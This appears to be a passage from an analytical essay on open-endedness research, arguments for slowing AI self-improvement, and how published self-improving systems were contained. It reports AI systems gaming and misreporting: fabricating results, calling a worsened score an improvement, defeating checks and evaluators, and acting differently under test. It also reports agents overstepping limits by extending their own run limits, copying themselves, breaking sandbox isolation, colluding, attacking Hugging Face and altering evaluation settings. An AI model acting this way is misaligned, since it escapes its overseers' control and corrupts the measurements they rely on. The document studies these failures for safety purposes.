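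Christiano's argument about shares is sound, but it depends on the size of the field. In 2019, Clune counted tens of thousands of researchers on the manual path and very few on AI-generating algorithms. A dozen safety researchers would hardly have changed the speed of the first group, but they might have been a substantial part of the second. Open-endedness has attracted far more money since then, so the difference is probably smaller now, but the argument still applies less well to a specialty than to AI as a whole.

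### Ways of staying out

People who accept the case for slowing can act on it in different ways, and the choice affects who bears the cost.

A researcher can decline to do open-endedness research, or stop doing it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Coxon's charge that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One person's absence may not slow anything, but a resignation can also draw attention. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported Coxon's resignation as a warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes".

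A laboratory can do the research and keep the findings private. Clune discussed this at length with people who thought he should not publicize AI-generating algorithms, and he found the decision difficult. He published the general idea but held back some methods for rewarding interesting environments because his team was still working on them. Secrecy can keep a method from careless developers, but it doesn't slow the laboratory that has the method, and it makes outside safety testing harder.

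**Campaigning for limits** is the only option that directly targets people who disagree. People who work in the field can also campaign, and some campaigners think that building these systems makes it a duty. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

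**Building something else.** Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a substitute in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the ones the data support:

$$P(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \sum_T P(T\mid \mathcal{D})\,P(y\mid x,T).$$

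Here $x$ is a question, $y$ a possible answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the data and $T$ a theory. When two theories fit the data equally well but disagree, the system should report its uncertainty instead of picking one. Scientists could use the system to choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent, blocking any proposed action whose estimated probability of causing harm is too high. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

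The Scientist AI proposal removes one source of danger that Clune feared, agents whose aims emerge from competition. But a person could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. An accurate scientific predictor could also speed up AI research, so the spillover problem would remain. Scientist AI may itself be open-ended in the strict sense, since it would fit the definition if it kept producing theories that surprised scientists and taught them something. In that case, it would be an alternative only to open-ended search that breeds agents.

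### The calls of 2026

During 2026, demands to slow AI came from companies, their employees and their critics. They differed considerably in what they asked for.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI. It said full recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived and was not inevitable, whereas Clune's case for taking part relies on inevitability. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industrywide pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described a more limited call for laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors. OpenAI also called for a global slowdown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies released new flagship models and filed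 to sell shares within the same fortnight. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) said that developers had ignored the 2023 call for a pause by the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

In July, employees of the leading AI laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 names on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later put the number at about 1,337. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, but any deliberate slowdown would require it.

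In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that laboratories slow their most advanced research. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) thought the warning did not go far enough, and noted that Amodei had admitted that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

The sharpest criticism came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that the company warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape control "yet races to build it first". It also says that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Future of Life Institute publicized the statement, but Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for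 AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, organized it.

The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Soares and leaders of the campaign group PauseAI also signed. Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) describes a protest by about a hundred people outside Anthropic's offices that day.

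The statement's demands are vague. The signatories say people must reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they don't call for a pause or propose a law. This vagueness probably helped unite them. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside people who want to stop building it. His signature is evidence that he distrusts Anthropic, not that he supports slower research.

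Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a clearer demand. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. His demand concerns self-improvement in general.

It is unclear whether Anthropic answered the November statement directly, but it had responded to similar accusations after Coxon's resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and said the company had always been open about the risks. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or add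 safeguards. The signatories objected partly to that policy. Constantin reports the Center for AI Safety's charge that a February revision dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause on its own. The Future of Life Institute quotes Amodei as saying that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". His critics object that this leaves room to continue.

Very few of these people mention open-endedness. The 2026 appeals concern recursive self-improvement or automated AI development. Bostrom wrote about technology in general, as did Sandbrink and colleagues, and Christiano wrote about RLHF. But Clune discusses open-ended search by name, as do Sheth and colleagues. The case for slowing open-endedness research is therefore mostly an application of general arguments.

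A ban on recursive self-improvement would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. It might not cover a simulated world in which agents compete and evolve while the program running the world stays the same, although Clune warned about that case.

### Would a pause make a later jump larger?

If researchers pause but chipmakers don't, computing power keeps growing, and a new algorithm found after the pause can immediately use far more of it than it could have before. Suppose the computing power available for one run triples each year and a pause delays the last missing idea by two years. The first run to use that idea would have nine times as much computing power as it would have had without the pause.

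This objection is stronger for open-ended search than for many other methods. Clune expected AI-generating algorithms to use extra computing power easily. He wrote that if vastly more computing power became available overnight, he would be much more confident that these algorithms would beat the manual path.

The objection assumes, however, that early research would make capabilities rise gradually. That is plausible if computing power is the main constraint, because researchers would have the right ideas early and their systems would improve as hardware did. If ideas are the main constraint, surplus computing power already exists, and finding the missing idea would cause a sudden jump in capabilities. More research would then make the jump happen sooner, while waiting would make it larger as hardware improved. Waiting could still be better if people used the time to improve alignment or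 containment.

A slowdown that also limited large data centers would avoid much of the problem of accumulated computing power, and a general AI slowdown would presumably reduce demand for chips. A pause on open-endedness research alone would do neither, since most of that demand comes from conventional AI. Campaigners for the narrower pause therefore have more reason to worry about this problem than campaigners for a general slowdown.

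### What would a limit cover?

It is hard to write a rule that covers open-endedness research. Under the standard definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, and a program with a fixed goal can qualify. Clune argues that AI-generating algorithms are not a kind of evolutionary computing, because the outer search could use several other mathematical methods. He also expected researchers to combine approaches until it was hard to tell which one a project was following.

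Recursive self-improvement isn't much easier to define. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the term for any AI contribution to better models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the article that researchers have for years used earlier models to help write the code for later ones. A ban based on the broad meaning would prohibit ordinary programming assistants in AI laboratories, while one based on the narrow meaning might not take effect until the process was already running without people.

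For an individual this is less of an obstacle, since a doctoral student can usually tell whether a thesis would make open-ended search more powerful. A funder can judge proposals one at a time. Governments need something they can inspect, and could regulate features of a run instead of the label:

- how much computing power it uses
- whether it produces agents that can act outside a sandbox
- whether those agents can change their own code or training
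- whether people review what the search keeps

POET and a program that composes music would both easily pass such a rule. The rule would also catch some directed searches, which is reasonable if they have the same dangerous features. It would do little to limit the spread of ideas, because a researcher can develop a powerful method on small, harmless systems and another group can later run it at scale.

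### The cost of delay

Slowing research also delays its benefits. Clune argued in 2019 that work on AI-generating algorithms would produce useful tools, such as programs that design neural networks automatically, long before it produced general AI. In 2026 he cited the diseases that superintelligence might cure.

Counting only people alive today, delaying powerful AI by a year would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This rough calculation assumes that powerful AI would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If it is exactly 10%, a year's delay would have to remove about a fourteenth of the risk.

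The first assumption overstates the harm of waiting, because no technology would end all deaths at once. Counting future generations would also strengthen the case for delay. Limiting only open-ended search would delay fewer benefits than calculated, because conventional AI could still deliver many of them.

But the calculation also assumes that a year's delay makes people safer. If the most important alignment work has to wait for systems that don't yet exist, a year's pause that starts too early delays everything, including that work, without reducing the risk.

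## What published self-improving systems disclosed and how they were contained

Builders and critics of open-ended systems both cite past systems as evidence. Between August 2024 and May 2025, researchers published five prominent systems in which a language model writes programs, runs or tests them, and builds on the better results. Jeff Clune and Cong Lu co-wrote the papers on all of them except Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. These cases therefore mostly show how one group of researchers behaves, and that group has written more about the dangers than most.

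Only the last of the five, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites itself. The other four produce research papers, agents or algorithms. They belong here because each automates part of the work of improving AI.

### The AI Scientist (August 2024)

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, set out to automate a whole research project in machine learning. A run starts from a small experiment that people have written, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The program then works through four stages:

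1. Propose research ideas in the light of its earlier ones, and drop any that a literature search finds too close to published work.
2. Edit the experiment's code, run it, and use the results to plan the next experiment, up to five times.
3. Write a paper.
4. Score the paper with an automated reviewer.

In the full design, the reviews go into an archive and influence later ideas. Lu and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments to run more projects in parallel, so they tested automated research in bulk rather than the full open-ended loop.

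Each generated paper cost about $10–15. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of four language models, the system turned 154 ideas on three topics into 83 papers. Average scores by topic ranged from 3.4 to 4.1, on a scale where papers accepted at a leading conference average about 6. The best paper scored 6. On a balanced set of past submissions, the automated reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers (65% against 66%), but it accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers.

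Lu and colleagues ran the program with what they call "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run, it kept launching copies of itself until someone stepped in. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the program sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Extending the limit was another way to finish the task, so this behavior can be explained without assuming a wish to escape. A limit therefore works only if the program can't change it. Lu and colleagues recommend strict sandboxing for anyone who uses their code, with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

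Lu and colleagues were just as frank about false results. One generated paper described a score that had worsened from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". An early version of the system sometimes invented an entire table because its instructions required extra experiments that it had not always run. A few ideas for language models scored well only because they leaked the answer into the input. For oversight, these failures may matter more than the run limits, since a busy supervisor would read the paper. Lu and colleagues advised people to treat the papers as hints to follow up rather than take them at face value. They released the code along with the papers and run files.

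### Automated Design of Agentic Systems (August 2024)

In the same month, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) described a system in which one language model designs agents for another. The designer, called the meta agent, reads an archive of earlier agents and writes a new one as a short program. It checks twice that the design is new, tests it on sample questions, repairs errors and adds it to the archive.

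After 30 rounds, the best agent for math problems answered 53.4% correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On a reading test, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The advantage on graduate-level science questions (34.6% against 31.6%) was within the margin of error. The meta agent never changed, so this was automated design rather than self-improvement. Hu and colleagues suggested a self-improving version as future work, and all three researchers helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared nine months later.

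The researchers ran all generated code in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer, and inspected the code by hand for harmful behaviour. They also put warnings in the code they released. They reported no misbehaviour and thought it highly unlikely that the models of the time would write overtly malicious code.

### The AI Scientist-v2 and its peer-review experiment (April 2025)

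The first AI Scientist needed a human-written experiment for every topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. The new program writes its own code and explores many versions of an experiment at once, as branches of a tree. It marks a branch for repair if the code crashes or a second model flags the charts as misleading. A language model picks the most promising of the other branches to extend.

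Yamada and colleagues cap a run at 15 hours. They say generated code runs immediately in a standard Python interpreter, and their main text does not mention a sandbox, although the first paper had urged users to adopt a strict one eight months earlier. They may well have used one without mentioning it there.

They then tested the program's work on human reviewers by sending three manuscripts, with the organizers' agreement, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which, and could opt out of reviewing such papers. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the bar for acceptance. The other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated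 papers belong in the scientific record.

People chose three of about 40 ideas, ran the program several times on each and submitted the best manuscript from each idea, so they did more of the work than the phrase "fully AI-generated" suggests. They were testing whether the program could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. Workshops are also easier to get into than the main conferences, typically accepting 60–80% of submissions rather than 20–30%.

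The most useful finding for oversight came from the team's own audit of the code behind the accepted paper. About 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, which could make the results unreliable. The reviewers, who were judging the paper and not the code, had raised other concerns, such as weak motivation and too few experiments.

An ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the experiment with the three short manuscripts. Such boards protect human participants, in this case the reviewers, and don't normally assess whether an AI system is safe to run. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which describes a program that rewrites its own code, states that the work needed no such approval because it involved no human subjects.

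### AlphaEvolve (May 2025)

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs and uses language models to repeatedly alter the better ones. An evaluator, which the user usually writes, scores each new version. Google DeepMind reported that the system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It also found a scheduling rule that freed up about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

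Google DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve's code private and published little about containment. The main protection against bad output is the evaluator, the code that checks the system's answers, and writing a good one is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked with the system, wrote in November 2025 that it was extremely good at finding loopholes in the evaluator.

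FunSearch, an older program-writing search (2023) from the same company, had the same problem. Some of its programs interfered with the scoring instead of solving the task, according to Alex Novikov, who worked on it. He thinks that having a model write code, and then running the code to judge it, is "particularly prone to reward hacking". His account appeared more than two years after FunSearch did, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collected first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour.

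### The Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025)

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent and a language model that stayed fixed throughout. Their program repeats three steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. High scores and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own tests, propose one new feature and write it into its own code. The result is a new agent.
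3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well. Keep it if it can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. On a second test, Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a program that kept only the current best agent would have missed it.

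This paper lists more safeguards than the other four. The agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access. They could change their own code but not the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive. The researchers monitored the changes, and the archive recorded where each one came from. The paper reports "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the main experiments.

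Unwanted behaviour did appear in a side experiment with a safety purpose. The language model sometimes made up results from tools it had not used, so Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this and scored each new agent from 0 to 2. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had defeated the check, against explicit instructions, without fixing the problem.

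A procedure that kept only the top score would have selected the cheat over the honest repair. The researchers could see what had happened because the archive kept the change. They had also hidden the checking code from the agents, because agents cheated this way more often when they could see that code.

| System | Measured gain | Safeguards named | Unwanted behaviour disclosed | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
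| The AI Scientist | Papers for $10–15 each; the best scored 6 | Time limits; sandbox advised afterwards | Changed its run limits; invented results | Code, papers, run files |
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | Math score of 53.4%, against 39.0% for hand-designed agents | Containers, manual inspection, warnings | None | Code |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | One of three papers passed workshop review | Time limits, ethics approval, agreed withdrawal | Inaccurate citations, flawed experiments | Code, workshop data |
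| AlphaEvolve | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | An evaluator, usually written by the user | Exploited loopholes in evaluators (reported later) | Results but not code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0% | Sandbox, time limits, restricted scope, monitoring, traceable lineage | Scored well by defeating a check | Code |

### How much the disclosures are worth as evidence

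A disclosure is better evidence if the researchers were looking for the behaviour, counted how often it occurred and let outsiders check. It also matters whether the safeguard was in place before the failure or added afterwards.

Researchers found most of the reported behaviour by accident. Hu and colleagues looked for harmful code and found none. Researchers noticed the run-limit edits and the defeated check while working on something else. The same is true of most cases in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, who mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Of their 26 accounts, 16 had never been documented before, and they note that such accounts usually circulate as informal anecdotes. Since so many new cases emerged when somebody asked, the published papers probably understate how common the behaviour is.

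None of the five papers gives a rate. Lu and colleagues write "in some cases" and "occasionally". Even the absence of misbehaviour says little without numbers. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of agents, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ agents is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Hu and colleagues describe five searches, one of 25 rounds and four of 30, with about one new agent per round, or roughly 145 agents in total. A behaviour that occurred in 1% of agents would have had a 23% chance of never appearing. The true chance is probably higher, because each agent borrows from earlier ones, so they aren't independent. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers set a better standard by counting the confirmed cases of cheating among all the methods its agents tried, which gives a rate that can be compared with later studies.

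Outside researchers have studied how well these systems perform more than how they behave. Joeran Beel and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the first AI Scientist. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) used the method of Hu and colleagues as its main reference and examined, among other things, when automated design is worth its cost. The best outside safety work is the permission-checking experiment, which exposed a weakness of archives that the builders of the Darwin Gödel Machine had not reported. It is unclear whether outside researchers have tried to reproduce the run-limit edits or the defeated check.

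The Darwin Gödel Machine's safeguards were much better timed than The AI Scientist's. It ran in a sandbox from the start, whereas Lu and colleagues recommended one after things had gone wrong. But The AI Scientist strained its containment, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine corrupted a measurement, which a sandbox can't prevent because the agent can do it from inside. Programs evolved without any language model have done something similar. Dharna and colleagues recall a 2001 experiment in which researchers tested self-copying programs in isolation to remove those that copied faster than their parents. The programs evolved to behave differently during the test.

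Later retellings can also blur the order of events. The 2026 collection, which Cong Lu and Clune co-wrote, describes The AI Scientist as running in a "controlled sandbox", while the 2024 paper described minimal sandboxing. Both could be true if the whole program ran on an isolated machine. But a reader of the later version would conclude that the program had pushed against proper containment, and a reader of the earlier one that there was hardly any. The account written closer to the event is safer to rely on.

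### Successors in 2026

Several later systems build on the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Live-SWE-Agent's design weakens the common safeguard of testing an agent before it is used, because nobody can have tested the version that finishes the task.

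In *Hyperagents*, the most fully documented successor, Zhang and colleagues let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as good a result as the original system's. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%. Part of that gain is trivial, since the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

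The more important result concerns the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues measure it as

$$\text{imp@}k = s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{start}},$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ is the test score of the initial agent and $s_{\text{best}}$ is that of the best agent produced from it in $k$ attempts. They took improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot training and used them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level math problems. With 50 attempts, the median gain was 0.63. The original procedure's median gain was zero. When they transferred only the improvement procedure, without the agent it had been improving, the gain was almost the same (0.62). Something general about how to improve an agent had carried over.

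Containment and disclosure are both better here than in 2024. Zhang and colleagues ran the code in containers with no general access to outside networks and hid the final test tasks from the agents. They released logs of every prompt, tool call, code change and failure, so an outsider could count incidents that the paper doesn't mention. They report no case of an agent gaming its evaluation, but they warn that hiding the final tests doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores that guide the search.

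Zhang and colleagues also prevented the agents from changing the evaluation procedure and, in the main experiments, the way parents were chosen. They say this improves both stability and safety. In a side experiment, they let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rewritten rules did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the researchers' own rule, though neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers list the fixed evaluation process as a limitation, even though it is one of their safeguards, and call letting agents change it a promising direction. They expect other safeguards to become strained, or even infeasible, as these systems grow more capable.

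Recursive's first published results also went further than most of these papers in describing attempts to cheat.

### What the OpenAI incident shows about isolation

Most of the reassuring evidence about sandboxes comes from models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's modifications. In July 2026, far more capable OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also reached the company's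 own research computers and changed evaluation settings. As in the older cases, agents interfered with the process that limits or scores them, but on a scale that no one could fix by stopping a single run. The comparison is imperfect because these agents were not an open-ended search, and a cybersecurity test calls for skills that a coding benchmark doesn't. A statement that agents "ran in a sandbox" was decent reassurance in 2025, but for current models readers also need evidence that somebody has tested the sandbox against equally capable agents.

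### Publish or withhold?

Four of the five teams released their code. Hu and colleagues argue that publication was a net benefit because it showed that anyone with paid access to a language model can easily build such a system without expensive hardware, which they thought the community should know. Lu and colleagues say they released The AI Scientist mainly to show what was already possible and hint at what was coming. Open code also lets outsiders find faults, as they did in the permission-checking experiment.

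The claim that these systems are easy to build can also count against publishing. The framework that Hu and colleagues gave their meta agent is under 100 lines long, so readers get a working example along with the warning. Released code doesn't necessarily become obsolete either, because someone who downloads an agent can keep upgrading the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one it had evolved with, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the simple starting agent on the same model.

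Some of the burden falls on people who had no say. Lu and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review, and generating a thousand submissions at $15 each would cost $15,000. Users can also ignore safety instructions once the code is public. The Darwin Gödel Machine team planned a more careful release, with sandboxing on by default and without components that grant elevated access to a computer. These measures protect careless users, but a determined user can undo them by editing the code.

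AlphaEvolve is a rough test of whether withholding code slows replication. Google DeepMind described the method but withheld the code, and others soon wrote open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that appeared five months after the announcement, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks and fell short on the other four. The comparison relies on published scores because nobody outside Google DeepMind could run the original. Even so, withholding the code seems to have delayed replication by months at most. Withholding the description as well might have delayed it longer, but would have left outsiders unaware that such systems worked.

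Disclosure doesn't require releasing code, though the dispute often treats the two as inseparable. A laboratory could publish how often its agents cheated, which safeguards failed and what it found in the logs, and give the working system only to selected testers. Nearly the opposite happened with AlphaEvolve, whose method spread quickly while the accounts of exploited evaluators came out later and in passing.

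For the systems of 2024 and 2025, publishing the code probably did more good than harm. Competitors could rebuild the systems, and much of their power came from language models that companies controlled and could in principle cut off. Both conditions could change. CodeEvolve reports good results with models that anyone can download and no company can cut off. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes that future versions rewrite their own training code and update the language model itself. Code that could do that well would be much more dangerous to release, because anyone who copied it could make it stronger without depending on someone else's model.

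## Whether open-ended methods are driving AI self-improvement

The case for each of the three options depends on a guess about how AI will come to improve itself. If open-ended search is the main route, a safety researcher who joins the field gains influence over that process, and a campaign that slows the field delays it. If the improvement comes mostly from coding agents and directed training at a few large laboratories, the researcher gains little influence over it and the campaign delays it very little. The case for redirecting the methods depends least on this guess, because a search for a chatbot's flaws is useful however the developer built the chatbot.

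The safety questions matter in both cases. An archive that ranks programs by outdated scores, or an agent that tampers with its own tests, would be just as much of a problem in a lab that doesn't call its work open-ended.

### Must a superhuman AI be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues make the boldest claim for open-endedness, which is that no AI can be superhuman without it. Their argument has roughly five steps:

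1. A superhuman AI can do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. Those tasks include making discoveries, and people make discoveries through open-ended invention, in which new knowledge builds on old.
3. So a superhuman AI must be open-ended.
4. A model trained passively on a fixed body of human data isn't open-ended and is unlikely to become so.
5. So the fastest path to superhuman AI combines such models with open-ended algorithms.

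The first three steps are plausible, but they don't quite prove "endless" discovery. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if an observer keeps being surprised by it and learning from it only up to some time horizon $\tau$. A machine that outdid every scientist for twenty years and then stopped making discoveries would be superhuman by their definition, but only finitely open-ended. Twenty years would still be long enough to concern anyone worried about risk.

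For the fourth step, Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is a skill that a system learns from experience. To keep surprising an observer, a system has to adapt to what it has already produced and what the observer now expects. Written records contain few good examples of this, because people seldom clearly record how an idea developed. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a suitable dataset in advance, though they accept that one could exist, since any superhuman AI will have learned from some finite body of data. In 2024 they predicted that scaling up passive training would soon stop being enough.

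Continued progress since 2024 neither confirms nor refutes that prediction, because the laboratories did not rely on passive training alone. The internal data that Anthropic showed METR in 2026 covered both pretraining on existing text and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

The fifth step is the weak point. The ability to make endless discoveries is a property of the finished AI, while open-ended search is a way of building one. A chemist trained with fixed exams may still discover things that no examiner had thought of. AlphaGo is a narrow example from AI, since it trained towards one fixed goal and still counts as open-ended by the formal definition.

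There are also many options between passive training and open-ended search. For example, a model can try things, receive a score and learn from the result while its goal stays fixed. The fourth step doesn't rule this out, and Hughes and colleagues partly accept it, because reinforcement learning is the first of the four paths they recommend, followed by self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms. Such a broad list makes their conclusion easier to believe but less informative about open-endedness as a separate field. A large laboratory could satisfy it using methods it would have adopted anyway.

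This leaves the more modest claim that open-ended search reaches the same results faster. POET supports this claim for obstacle courses, but whether it holds for AI research is an empirical question.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

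The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

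*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, which is one reason to take the result seriously. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The case for acceleration therefore depends on internal models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it was open to several plausible interpretations. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but readers can't check much of the evidence for it.

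None of this shows that open-ended search played any part. METR estimated how fast the models improved, and the published findings don't identify a search method as the cause. Successive Claude models might well count as open-ended for a human observer, as AlphaGo's successive versions did, but so might the output of any good laboratory staffed entirely by people. Calling them open-ended therefore doesn't explain what is driving the progress.

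The companies' public statements suggest that coding agents are driving AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out to measure how such agents are speeding up the company's research, using indicators such as experiments and lines of code changed. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after receiving a prompt that The Decoder describes as fairly underspecified. The agent had some freedom in how to proceed, but someone had still told it what to produce.

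Safety rules can respond to the speed-up even if no one knows which method caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A rule based on acceleration would catch self-improvement through coding agents, which a rule about open-ended search would miss.

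### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can come up with research ideas, rather than just speed up research. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent their own training method that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access.

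GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

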